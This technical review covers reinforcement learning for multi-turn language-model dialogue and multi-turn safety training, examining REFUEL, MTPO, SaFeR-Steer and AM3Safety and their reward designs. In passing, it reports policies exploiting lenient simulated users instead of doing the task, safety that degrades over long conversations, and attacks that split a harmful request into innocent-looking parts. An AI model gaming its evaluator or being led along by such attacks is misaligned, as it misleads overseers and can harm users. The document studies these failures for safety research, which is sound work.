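$$Q^{\pi_t}(s,y) - Q^{\pi_t}(s,y') = \frac{1}{\eta}\Big[\ln\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y\mid s)}{\pi_t(y\mid s)} - \ln\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y'\mid s)}{\pi_t(y'\mid s)}\Big].$$

In the cake conversation, the allergy question had a Q-value of 1.4 and a probability of 0.25, and the recipe had a Q-value of 1.0 and a probability of 0.75. With $\eta = 1$, the update changes these probabilities to about 0.332 and 0.668. The log-ratios are 0.284 and −0.116, which differ by 0.4, exactly as the Q-values do.

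The Q-values themselves are still unknown, so REFUEL estimates their difference from rollouts. The model writes two replies to the same history and then continues both conversations with the user to the end. Call the finished conversations $\tau$ and $\tau'$. The average reward of all the conversations that could follow a reply is that reply's Q-value, so $r(\tau) - r(\tau')$ is an unbiased estimate of the difference. A single pair gives a noisy estimate, since the user may happen to respond well in one conversation and badly in the other. But a least-squares fit tends towards the average of noisy targets, so training can simply minimise

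$$\Big(\frac{1}{\eta}\Big[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid s)}{\pi_t(y\mid s)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y'\mid s)}{\pi_t(y'\mid s)}\Big] - \big[r(\tau) - r(\tau')\big]\Big)^2.$$

If both conversations end right after the reply, this loss is the same as that of REBEL, an earlier single-turn method from some of the same researchers. *MTSA* (2025) applies the multi-turn loss to safety training.

Gao and colleagues also prove a guarantee. After $T$ rounds, at least one of the policies produced falls short of any comparison policy $\pi^*$ by at most the order of

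$$H\sqrt{1/T} + H\sqrt{C_s\, C_y\, \epsilon}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the average squared error of the regression. The factors $C_s$ and $C_y$ measure how much more often $\pi^*$ reaches a given history, or gives a given reply, than the policies in training do. If the model in training never asks clarifying questions, $C_y$ is infinite for any policy that asks them, and the bound guarantees nothing (the bound in *COBALT* has a similar weakness). The proof also starts from a uniformly random policy, and its bound tightens as $T$ grows, whereas the main experiment started from a trained chat model and ran for two rounds.

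### Covariate shift

A learner faces *covariate shift* when its inputs in use differ from those in training, but the right response to any given input stays the same. In dialogue, the inputs are conversation histories, so low training error on logged histories may be weak evidence of how well a model converses.

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model tutoring maths that makes a small mistake in its first turn. A real student would object or become confused. The training logs contain only expert tutoring, so the model has never practised recovering from a mistake, and its next reply is likely to be worse.

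They also bound the effect. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the average distance between the trained policy and the policy behind the logs at turn $i$, counting from zero, and let $R_{\max}$ be the largest possible reward per turn. The returns of the two policies then differ by at most

$$R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\varepsilon_i.$$

An early deviation counts for more because it affects every later history. With $\varepsilon_i = 0.02$ at every turn, the bound is 0.3 $R_{\max}$ for five turns and 1.1 $R_{\max}$ for ten, so doubling the length nearly quadruples it. Wang and colleagues conclude that errors compound quadratically when a model trains on fixed histories. The bound alone does not show this, because it is an upper limit on the difference between any two policies and applies equally when the trained policy is the better one. Experiments are needed to determine whether training on such histories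 does harm, and how much.

A bandit-trained model avoids covariate shift if the developer keeps generating fresh conversation histories with the current model, so covariate shift is also not a reason to use a longer horizon.

### What the REFUEL baselines show

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on opening prompts from UltraInteract, a collection of reasoning tasks, with Llama-3.1-70B playing the user for up to five turns. They then ran 500 test dialogues. At each turn, GPT-4 chose between the trained model's dialogue and the original model's, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

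All the versions in the table use the REBEL regression and the same reward model, which takes the whole dialogue as input. This keeps the amount of dialogue judged constant, so the comparison separates the effects of the other two choices, the source of the histories and the horizon.

| Histories | Replies compared | Which replies training adjusts | Turn 1 (%) | Turn 5 (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
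| Logged | Logged | Last only | 51.6 | 42.2 | 46.72 |
| Logged | Fresh | Last only | 60.0 | 48.4 | 51.52 |
| On-policy | Fresh | Last only | 55.2 | 57.8 | 54.24 |
| Logged | Fresh | Any turn, with rollouts to the end | 58.3 | 54.6 | 54.18 |
| On-policy | Fresh | Any turn, with rollouts to the end (REFUEL) | 55.2 | 58.6 | 56.64 |

Training entirely on logged data made the model slightly worse than the original. Letting it write its own replies added 4.8 points, and letting it write its own histories added another 2.7. The longer horizon then added 2.4. About three quarters of the ten-point difference between the first and last rows comes from the first two changes, which a bandit formulation also allows. The order of these last two changes, own histories and longer horizon, hardly matters here. When the longer horizon comes first, it adds 2.7 points, and letting the model write its own histories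 then adds 2.5.

Even the 2.4-point gain may not come entirely from accounting for later turns. The versions with a one-turn horizon train only on the last reply of each dialogue, while REFUEL also trains on earlier replies. The comparison doesn't include a version that trains on the earlier replies using only their immediate scores, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from training on those replies at all.

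The gain is also not large compared with the noise. With 500 dialogues, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points at each turn. Averaging over five turns lowers this error, but by less if results within a dialogue are strongly correlated. Depending on that correlation, a gap of 2.4 points is between 0.8 and 1.7 standard errors if the results for the two methods are independent.

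REFUEL also does worse than several baselines at the first turn, scoring 55.2% against 60.0% for REBEL with logged histories and fresh replies. The table offers little evidence that REFUEL trades quality in its first reply for quality in later ones. The on-policy version with the one-turn horizon has the same first-turn score as REFUEL, and the logged version with the longer horizon scores 58.3%. If the lower first-turn score reflects a real difference, it seems to be associated with on-policy histories. REFUEL's lead over the on-policy one-turn version is concentrated in turns three and four, at 4.6 and 4.8 points, and shrinks to 0.8 points at turn five.

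Results were less consistent with other optimisers. With DPO, fresh replies added 5.9 points, on-policy histories added 2.0, and the longer horizon added 1.1 on logged histories. With RLOO, a simpler policy-gradient method, fresh replies lowered the average by 2.1 points, while the longer horizon raised it by 5.9. Gao and colleagues did not run a PPO baseline because its extra value network would have needed too much memory, so their experiment does not show how REFUEL compares with a method that learns a critic.

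The REFUEL paper stresses that its method beats the 70-billion-parameter Llama model in long dialogues. REFUEL leads by 4.2 points at turn four and 3.2 points at turn five. Over all five turns, the larger model is still ahead, at 61.24%, because its early replies are much better.

### When the user's questions are fixed in advance

In a second set of experiments, the user's messages came from existing datasets, including Anthropic HH, a collection of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. The model's replies could not change these messages, but they still entered the history and so affected what it wrote later. GPT-4 again compared each dialogue with the original model's, this time judging whole dialogues.

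| Win rate (%) | Logged histories, last reply | On-policy histories, last reply | Logged histories, any turn with rollouts | REFUEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 79.6 | 80.2 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| UltraInteract | 70.4 | 73.4 | 34.4 | 79.6 |

REFUEL leads the best baseline by 6.2 points on UltraInteract. Its lead on Anthropic HH is less clear, at 2.6 points, or about one standard error. Anthropic HH is related to safety, but a single win rate does not separate harmlessness from helpfulness.

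Surprisingly, training every turn on logged histories, with rollouts to the end, produced a model that won only 34.4% of the time against the original. RLOO did similarly badly, at 33.3%, so the problem is not specific to one optimiser. The same combination had worked reasonably well with a simulated user. A longer horizon can evidently do damage when the model is trained on histories it would not have produced. Developers take that risk if they lengthen the horizon in an existing pipeline of logged conversations without changing anything else.

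### MTPO: preferences between whole conversations

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues at Google (2024) use no reward scores. In their method, multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), a judge reads two finished conversations that began from the same prompt and picks the better one. They compare whole conversations because, they argue, raters cannot judge a clarifying question without seeing what comes after it. Their other example is selling, where a high opening price can look like a mistake by itself but be part of a strategy that raises the final price.

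A group of raters may on average prefer conversation A to B, B to C, and C to A, a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce. There may then be no highest-scoring policy, so MTPO looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average. Such a policy is a *Nash equilibrium* of a game in which two policies each hold a conversation and the judge picks the winner. Because the game is symmetric, training needs only one model, which plays against itself.

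A Q-value in this game is the chance of winning after a given reply, less a penalty for straying from a reference policy $\mu$:

$$Q_\alpha^{\pi,\pi'}(s_h,y_h) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\mathcal{P}(\tau \succ \pi') - \alpha\sum_{h'=h}^{H}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)[s_{h'}] \;\Big|\; s_h, y_h\Big].$$

$\mathcal{P}(\tau \succ \pi')$ is the probability that the judge prefers the finished conversation $\tau$ to one held by the opponent $\pi'$. The opponent starts from the first message, not from $s_h$. Even the best reply to a bad history can have a low Q-value, because the opponent may have avoided that history. In REFUEL, by contrast, the two conversations are identical up to the reply being compared.

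The update has the same exponential form as REFUEL's, with an added pull towards the reference policy:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid s) \propto \mu(y\mid s)^{\alpha\eta_t}\,\pi_t(y\mid s)^{1-\alpha\eta_t}\,e^{\eta_t Q_\alpha^{\pi_t,\pi_t}(s,y)}.$$

Shani and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by $t$. The proof assumes the algorithm can compute every Q-value exactly. Their experiments used a learned critic instead, and they trained T5 language models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards.

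#### Education Dialogue

In the main experiment, a teacher model teaches a topic to a simulated student. The student has a preferred way of learning, such as class discussion or hands-on work, which the teacher does not know beforehand. Google's Gemini Ultra model generated the training conversations and the preferences.

The single-turn RLHF baseline used a judge that compared two replies at one turn, with instructions to consider their effect on the whole conversation. Multi-turn RLHF learned a reward for finished conversations. The table gives results over 1,000 conversations, with Gemini Ultra as the judge. MTPO-τ is a variant of MTPO that plays against a mixture of the current and reference policies.

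| Comparison | 770M model (%) | 3B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers multi-turn RLHF to single-turn RLHF | 54.8 | 82.0 |
| Judge prefers MTPO-τ to single-turn RLHF | 72.3 | 95.1 |
| Judge prefers MTPO-τ to multi-turn RLHF | 71.2 | 86.1 |

The first row comes closest to comparing a bandit with an MDP, and its result depends heavily on model size. The third row shows that much of MTPO's advantage comes from learning preferences directly instead of fitting a reward to them, which is separate from the choice between a bandit and an MDP.

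Single-turn and multi-turn RLHF also differ in how much of the conversation the judge sees. Another baseline partly separates the effect of this difference from that of the horizon. For each pair of replies, Shani and colleagues continued both conversations to the end and had the judge compare the outcomes. They then trained the model on these better-informed labels one turn at a time. This gave no improvement over ordinary single-turn RLHF. With a smaller judge, Flan-T5 XL, the better-informed version won only 48.5% of comparisons with the ordinary one, and multi-turn RLHF beat the better-informed version 59.2% of the time.

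This result counts against the idea that a judge with foresight is enough. Shani and colleagues suggest that the labels went out of date because they described outcomes under the policy that produced the data, and the policy then changed. The same would happen in the answer, refuse or ask example, where asking is worth 0.6 or −1.2 depending on what the model does with the user's response. Zhang and colleagues did get better clarifying questions using labels based on outcomes one turn ahead, but their conversations had only one later reply to predict.

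#### Car Dealer

In the second task, a model plays a car dealer and tries to sell at the highest price, which serves as an explicit reward. Reinforcement learning on the price reached an average reward of 58.4, and MTPO reached 57.1 with preferences computed from the same prices. With stored preference data, MTPO reached 58.6 and multi-turn RLHF reached 53.2. Preferences between whole conversations were thus about as useful for training as the price. All of these methods look ahead to the end of the conversation, so the results don't show how a method that looks only one turn ahead would have performed.

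### A preference at every turn

Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, keep the idea of a game but ask for a comparison after every turn. Two policies start from the same user message and hold separate conversations. At turn $h$, the first player's reward is the probability that the judge prefers its conversation so far:

$$r(s_h,y_h,s'_h,y'_h) = \mathcal{P}\big([s_h,y_h] \succ [s'_h,y'_h]\big).$$

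Each player tries to maximise the sum of these rewards. The setup is a *Markov game*, which extends an MDP to more than one player. It is partially observable because each policy sees only its own transcript. Feedback on every turn is meant to make credit assignment easier than a single verdict at the end would.

The basic algorithm, MPO, needs on the order of $H^4/\epsilon^2$ updates to come within $\epsilon$ of an equilibrium. A second version, OMPO, uses the preferences from the last two rounds to predict those in the next round, and needs on the order of $H/\epsilon$ updates. In small artificial worlds where the researchers could compute the Q-values exactly, OMPO came very close to equilibrium after 100 updates, while MPO took 2,000.

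With language models, the difference was slight. The researchers trained Mistral-7B for three rounds and tested it on MT-bench-101, a set of multi-turn conversations that GPT-4o mini scores from 1 to 10. The model scored 6.22 before this training, 6.73 with MPO and 6.78 with OMPO. The baselines SPPO and iterative DPO learned from comparisons between whole conversations. SPPO reached 6.58, while iterative DPO peaked at 6.36 and then fell to 5.39, well below the model's original score.

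In their practical algorithm, Wu, Viano and colleagues replaced the Q-value with the judge's immediate preference between two replies to the same history. They therefore tested something close to a contextual bandit with on-policy histories and feedback on every turn, so the result is not a clear win for the MDP, even though the paper presents DPO as a bandit method. Estimating the Q-value from the rest of the conversation instead helped a little in the first two rounds, but by the third the win rates were about the same. One likely reason is that tests of this family mostly use scripted user messages, so a reply has little influence on what comes next.

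### Later tests of the horizon

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of the horizon more directly. The reward for a reply is the average score of simulated conversations that follow it. The window $w$ is the number of future turns simulated, so at $w = 0$ the reward covers only the immediate reply. On a document-editing task, the versions with a window of one to three turns produced documents closer to the target, in fewer words and with more interaction, than the versions with immediate rewards. Widening the window generally improved results.

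The better-known figures from this work don't isolate the effect of the horizon. The average improvement of 18.5% in task performance is relative to a Llama model without this training, including a version prompted to ask questions. In a study with 201 people, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%, compared with models trained in other ways. The study is still valuable because almost every other result in this literature depends on simulated users.

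*Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner comparison. The method first fits a model of the Q-value to the outcomes of logged conversations, then uses this model as the reward for ordinary single-turn GRPO. The improved policy is then used to collect the next batch of conversations. The short-sighted baseline also uses GRPO over the same four rounds of deployment, but with $\gamma = 0$. The table shows the average discounted return on new instances of six negotiation tasks for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model.

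| Task | Untrained | One-turn horizon | Whole-conversation Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling an item at a good price | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Splitting a sum of money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Negotiating a job offer | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Agreeing on a joint project | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

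Averaged over the six tasks, the one-turn horizon raises the return from 0.47 to 0.56 and the longer horizon raises it to 0.62, so the one-turn horizon achieves about 60% of the total gain. The two do about equally well when the only issue is a price. The longer horizon helps most in three of the four tasks with several issues, where a negotiator can concede something unimportant now for something valuable later. Jiang and colleagues saw this behaviour emerge in two of them. In the fourth, dividing camping supplies, there was no gain. Some of these differences are uncertain because each average comes from three training runs and the standard errors reach 0.06 for the one-turn version.

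Training methods that account for later turns can also fail to improve a model. A PPO baseline with a learned value estimate averaged 0.47 on these tasks, the same as the untrained model.

### Training with no earlier turns at all

In some studies, "single-turn training" means training only on opening questions, which is narrower than a bandit with dialogue histories. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained this way solve problems well but revise poorly, tending to repeat an answer after a user tells them it is wrong. For one model with 32 billion parameters, the share of "effective" answers over several turns, a measure of this ability to revise, fell from 78.0% to 65.7% after such training.

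*DRIFT* (2026) trained all its models on mathematics and found that how far single-turn training falls behind multi-turn training depends on the task. On similar mathematics problems, single-turn training came close to multi-turn training, mainly because the first answer was more often right. On other subjects, single-turn training helped little because the model had not learned to use feedback that its last answer was wrong. Multi-turn training generalized to those subjects much better.

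A bandit's context can include a failed attempt and the user's complaint, so neither result shows that a bandit is inadequate. *COBALT* trained models on such histories with a one-turn horizon, and the models became better at revising.

### When the simulated user is wrong

Generating on-policy histories requires a conversation partner, which during training is nearly always another model. Wang and colleagues show that the same kind of bound applies to errors in the simulated user as to errors in the policy, with $\varepsilon_i$ replaced by the distance between the simulated and real users at each turn. They then trained Gemma-3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on mathematics conversations and document editing. The second column gives the percentage of correct final answers, and the third gives a measure of similarity to the target document, out of 100.

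| Training | Mathematics | Editing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Fixed histories | 85.0 | 33.8 |
| Interaction with a prompted user model | 89.3 | 26.1 |
| Interaction with a fine-tuned user model | 91.5 | 34.6 |

In mathematics, training through interaction scored 4.3 points higher than training on fixed histories, even with the cruder user model, although results varied considerably between the three runs (standard deviation 3.4). In editing, the same change left the model scoring well below its starting point. Prompted user models tend to accept wrong answers or give away the solution, and a policy can learn to exploit this instead of doing the task.

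Fine-tuning the simulated user undid the damage, but the editing score was then only 0.8 points higher than with fixed histories, which is within the variation between runs. The comparison also changes two things at once, since the interactive versions have both on-policy histories and a reward at the end of the conversation. Wang and colleagues describe the fine-tuned simulator as matching human behaviour, but its training conversations came from a larger language model, Qwen3-235B, playing the user.

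## How is a whole conversation scored for safety, and does that help?

Safety has no natural overall score, unlike a negotiation, where the final price can serve as the reward for the whole conversation. One dangerous reply out of ten may do all the harm, so a developer who trains on whole conversations has to decide how much weight to give that reply relative to the nine good ones. Scoring the whole conversation seems to help, but in the case with the most detailed experiments, most of the improvement came from including conversations in the training data. The method of combining the scores accounted for about a tenth of the improvement.

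### Does safety learned on single prompts carry over?

OpenAI acknowledged in an August 2025 blog post that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a ChatGPT conversation grows longer. The post is quoted in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*, a news article on the site aggregoctt. In OpenAI's example, the model correctly points to a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, gives an answer that breaks its rules. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced changes meant to catch risk that emerges gradually. In tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time*.

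In *SaFeR-Steer*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the gap in safety between single prompts and conversations. They took Qwen2.5-VL, which reads images as well as text, and compared versions trained with several published single-question safety methods. The table gives safety pass rates for the three-billion-parameter model.

| Safety training | Single-turn tests (%) | Multi-turn tests (%) | Gain, single-turn | Gain, multi-turn |
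|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.30 | 12.55 | | |
| MM-DPO | 59.99 | 13.10 | 11.7 | 0.6 |
| SPA-VL | 73.53 | 23.81 | 25.2 | 11.3 |
| TIS | 73.20 | 26.94 | 24.9 | 14.4 |
| SaFeR-VLM | 72.02 | 32.38 | 23.7 | 19.8 |

TIS falls from 73.20 on single replies to 26.94 on whole conversations, but the two tests use different pass marks. A single reply passes if it gets the top score of 3 on a scale from −3 to 3, while a conversation passes if its turns average at least 2.8. Because scores are whole numbers, a four-turn conversation needs a 3 on every turn, and a ten-turn conversation, the longest in the benchmark, can lose only two points in total. The judge gives 0 to a refusal that offers nothing else, which loses three points, so one such refusal fails a conversation of any length in the benchmark. A low multi-turn score can therefore reflect curt refusals as well as dangerous replies.

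The score of the model with no safety training also fell, from 48.30 to 12.55, so the multi-turn tests are harder for every model. Comparing each method with that model on the same tests is more informative. More than half of TIS's gain over it carried over to conversations, but almost none of MM-DPO's did. Hu and colleagues write that every method trained on single turns lost over 40% of its safety score, but in their own figures the seven-billion-parameter version of SaFeR-VLM lost only 26%, falling from 74.48 to 55.19. Safety learned on single prompts generally transfers poorly to conversations, though the size of the loss varies greatly by method.

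Text-only chat models have similar trouble. *SafeDialBench* (Cao, 2026) used seven kinds of multi-turn attack across 22 scenarios, and the attacks succeeded between 52% and 70% of the time against most models. The models were better at identifying a risk than at handling it or holding a consistent position afterwards. *TRACE* (2026) cites this benchmark as evidence that a conversation can be unsafe even when each turn is safe. Yet TRACE is trained only on pairs of replies to single requests and then tested on multi-turn attacks, so its designers evidently think single-turn training can still help.

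### From turn scores to one score

Suppose a judge scores the safety of every reply from 0 to 1. A developer can take the score of the final turn, the mean, the minimum, or a mixture of the last two:

$$\lambda \min_t s_t + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t .$$

The table applies these rules to five conversations, with $\lambda = 0.5$ for the mixture.

| Conversation | Turn scores | Final turn | Mean | Minimum | Mixture |
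|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe throughout | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Middling throughout | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fails at turn 1 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Fails at turn 3 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Fails at turn 4 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Scoring only the final turn works when a model is writing a program, because the last version replaces the earlier ones, but in a conversation the user still has whatever the model disclosed at turn three. In the table, this rule gives the conversations that fail at turns one and three the same score, 0.9, as the one that is safe throughout.

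A conversation with one dangerous reply can have the same mean safety score as one with four middling replies. A single failure also lowers the mean less as the conversation gets longer. Nine replies at 0.9 and one at 0.1 average 0.82, which is higher than the mean for the middling conversation in the table.

With the minimum, one unsafe reply is enough to give the whole conversation a low score, which is closer to what most developers want. But once a reply has scored 0.1, nothing the model does afterwards can raise the conversation's score, so training doesn't reward it for recovering. The mixture still rewards recovery to some extent. After the failure at turn three, the conversation scores 0.4 if the reply at turn four is good and 0.3 if it is also bad.

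The MDP objective adds up rewards, so it can't use a conversation's minimum score directly. A developer can instead reward each turn with the change in the lowest score so far. The conversation that fails at turn three then earns 0.9, 0, −0.8 and 0, which add up to the minimum of 0.1. This helps training because the penalty falls on the turn that did the damage and not on the harmless fourth reply.

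None of these rules can correct a wrong turn score. If a user divides a harmful request into four innocent-looking parts and the judge gives each reply 0.9, the final score, the mean, the minimum and the mixture are all 0.9. To catch this, the judge has to read the earlier turns when it scores a reply, or read the finished transcript and score it as a whole.

### A separate budget for harm

Instead of putting helpfulness and safety on one scale, a developer can limit harm directly. A *constrained MDP* keeps two totals, a reward $r$ and a cost $c$, and asks for the most reward that a policy can earn within a budget $d$:

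$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d .$$

The usual way to solve this is to train on $r_t - \mu c_t$ while adjusting $\mu$, the weight on harm. $\mu$ rises while the policy exceeds its harm limit and falls when the policy is well below it. Safe RLHF applies this method to single replies, using one model trained on human judgements of helpfulness and another trained on judgements of harm. Over a conversation, the harm from every turn counts towards the same limit.

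The budget limits the average over conversations, not how unsafe replies are spread among them. A limit of 0.01 unsafe replies per conversation allows one unsafe reply in every hundred conversations, or ten in one conversation out of a thousand. If the second pattern is worse, the developer has to define the cost differently, such as 1 for any conversation that contains an unsafe reply.

*AM3Safety* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) frames multi-turn safety as a constrained MDP in which the average safety score per turn must reach a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, all five conversations in the table above would pass. In practice, though, the paper trains the model on a weighted sum of helpfulness and safety. The weights stay fixed even when the average falls below the threshold, so the constraint is not enforced. A large enough gain in helpfulness can therefore outweigh a lapse in safety,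 which a working constraint would prevent.

### How SaFeR-Steer trains

SaFeR-Steer begins with single questions about images. A language model expands each question into the user's side of a conversation of up to ten turns. Some of these scripts are harmless, some hide a risk behind neutral questions, and some are attacks that already worked against a fixed model.

Training then begins with a supervised stage. GPT-4o mini plays the user and adapts the scripted messages to the conversation, while Gemini 3 Pro answers under written safety guidelines. Hu and colleagues keep a conversation only if its least safe reply clears one threshold and its average helpfulness clears another. The model being trained, called the student, learns to imitate the replies in the 12,934 conversations that remain.

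The student is then trained with reinforcement learning on another 2,000 scripts. A *tutor* model reads the history and the student's reply, scores the reply, and rewrites the next user message to target any weakness in it. Because the next history depends on the student's reply, this stage is a true turn-level MDP with on-policy histories. The student holds five conversations from each script, and GRPO compares them.

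The score for each conversation is the *trajectory-consistent safety reward*, or TCSR. At every turn it applies the mixture to the scores so far:

$$\tilde r_t = \lambda\, m_t + (1-\lambda)\,\bar s_t, \qquad m_t = \min_{j\le t} s_j, \qquad \bar s_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{j\le t} s_j .$$

A conversation's return is the sum of these values over all its turns, and its advantage is that return minus the average for the group of five. Every token of every reply in the conversation gets the same advantage, so training makes even a safe reply less likely if the conversation's return is below average. The algorithm relies on many comparisons to identify which replies lowered the return.

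Hu and colleagues designed TCSR to penalise models that start safely and fail late, but the sum as written penalises early failures more. The running minimum stays low after a failure, so a failure at turn one lowers all four terms, while a failure at turn four lowers only one. The table shows the result when the five conversations from the previous table form one GRPO group, again with $\lambda = 0.5$.

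| Conversation | TCSR return | Advantage | Advantage if the mixture counts once, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe throughout | 3.60 | +0.95 | +0.34 |
| Middling throughout | 2.80 | +0.15 | +0.14 |
| Fails at turn 1 | 1.17 | −1.48 | −0.16 |
| Fails at turn 3 | 2.57 | −0.08 | −0.16 |
| Fails at turn 4 | 3.10 | +0.45 | −0.16 |

The conversation that ends in an unsafe reply earns a higher return than the one that is middling throughout, so training makes all the replies in the first conversation more likely, including the unsafe one. Penalizing early failures more heavily may be reasonable, since they give a malicious user more to build on. But a reward meant to discourage late failures should not give a late failure a positive advantage. Applying the mixture once, to the finished conversation, would avoid the problem.

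### Separating the data from the objective

The experiments on the three-billion-parameter model let us estimate how much each part of SaFeR-Steer contributes. The scores are pass rates on the multi-turn tests.

| Training | Safety (%) | Helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.55 | 27.13 |
| Supervised, single-turn data | 21.77 | 41.92 |
| Supervised plus GRPO, single-turn data | 17.14 | 32.39 |
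| Supervised, multi-turn data | 41.61 | 57.57 |
| Full SaFeR-Steer | 55.54 | 70.24 |
| Full, without TCSR | 51.09 | 65.91 |
| Full, without adaptive user messages | 51.09 | 63.96 |
| Full, without the supervised start | 24.48 | 42.44 |

The two supervised versions have the same objective but different training data, and switching from single questions to conversations adds 19.8 points. Supervised training on conversations closes 29.1 points of the 43.0-point gap between the original model and the full system. This training doesn't reward the student for what comes later, because the student only learns to copy a given reply to a given history. Other models wrote those histories, and a contextual bandit could have used the same conversations.

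Reinforcement learning adds the other 13.9 points. It still adds 9.5 without TCSR, so TCSR accounts for 4.5. That contribution is probably real despite the oddity in the formula, since TCSR adds between 3.1 and 7.0 points on all five parts of the benchmark. With 3,227 test conversations, the sampling error of each average is about one point, but that doesn't include how much the result would vary if the model were retrained.

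It is less certain what the 4.5 points measure, because Hu and colleagues do not state what reward replaced TCSR in the comparison or what value of $\lambda$ they used. If the replacement was a plain sum of the turn scores, both versions count the scores through the end of the conversation and differ only in how they add them up. The table has no version that uses on-policy conversations but credits each reply only with its own score. That version would have shown how much the longer horizon contributes to safety.

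Reinforcement learning on single questions lowered the safety score from 21.77 to 17.14. On the part of the benchmark derived from MM-SafetyBench, an existing set of image-based tests, the score fell from 18.29 to 6.30. Reinforcement learning on conversations helped little without supervised training first, probably because a model that seldom replies well produces few good conversations for GRPO to reinforce.

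Two other facts suggest that conversational data may not be indispensable. At seven billion parameters, SaFeR-VLM, which learned from single turns, scored 55.19 for safety in conversations, while supervised training on SaFeR-Steer's conversations scored 50.31. The full SaFeR-Steer system scored 64.89, but the multi-turn tests come from much the same pipeline as its training data. The test conversations are different, but only SaFeR-Steer's student model has practised with this style of user.

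### Counting turns until the first failure

A pass rate doesn't show when a conversation went wrong. Hu and colleagues therefore use survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment. Here the event is not a death but the first reply that scores below 2 on the scale from −3 to 3. A conversation that ends without such a reply is *censored*, meaning it was safe for as long as anyone observed it.

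The survival curve $S(t)$ is the probability that a conversation gets past turn $t$ without a failure. The Kaplan–Meier method estimates it by multiplying the survival rates at each turn:

$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{i \le t}\Big(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\Big),$$

where $n_i$ is the number of conversations still running and safe when turn $i$ begins, and $d_i$ is the number that fail there. Suppose that 10 of 100 conversations fail at turn two, 30 end safely after turn three, and 12 of the remaining 60 fail at turn four. The estimate is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Simply counting the 22 failures would give 0.78, which is too optimistic because 30 of the conversations never faced turn four.

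On all five parts of the benchmark, and at both model sizes, SaFeR-Steer's curve stays above the original model's, which often falls below one half within ten turns. Hu and colleagues correctly conclude that training moves failures to later turns, but a model that had become equally safer at every turn would also have a later first failure on average. Showing that a model resists gradual pressure would require the failure rate at each turn, $d_i/n_i$. That rate would rise over the conversation if the pressure were working, and would stay flat in a well-trained model.

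The method also assumes that conversations that end early would have failed at the same rate as the others if they had continued. This may not hold in a benchmark whose designers chose the conversation lengths. Failure is also defined broadly, as any score below 2, which includes refusing without offering an alternative. The curves therefore partly measure how long it takes a model to give such a refusal.

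### AM3Safety: weighting the turns where the model wavers

AM3Safety, which a later revision renames TAD-Align, also trains models that read images, but it gives some turns more weight than others. It starts by teaching the model to refuse, using about 500 examples, some 60% of them refusals. GRPO then trains on about 7,000 conversations with eight rollouts each. Zhu and colleagues reason that a turn deserves attention if the eight rollouts get very different safety scores, because the model has not settled how to behave there. Each turn gets an urgency

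$$U_t = \mathrm{Var}_t + \lambda \max(0,\ \tau - \bar r_t),$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_t$ is the variance of the eight safety scores and $\bar r_t$ is their mean. The second term raises the urgency of turns where the average falls below a threshold $\tau$, so that a model which is consistently unsafe does not escape notice. Here $\lambda$ sets the size of that penalty and has nothing to do with the mixture. A softmax converts the urgencies into weights $\alpha_t$ that add up to one, and the reward for a conversation is

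$$r = \sum_t \alpha_t\big(\beta\, r_t^{\text{help}} + r_t^{\text{safe}}\big).$$

The size of this effect depends on the scale of the scores, because a softmax exaggerates large differences and flattens small ones. Suppose the rollouts of a four-turn conversation agree except at one turn, where half score 4 out of 10 and half score 8. The variance at that turn is 4, and it gets 95% of the weight. If the judge records the same scores as 0.4 and 0.8, the variance is 0.04 and the turn gets 26%, barely more than an equal share of 25%.

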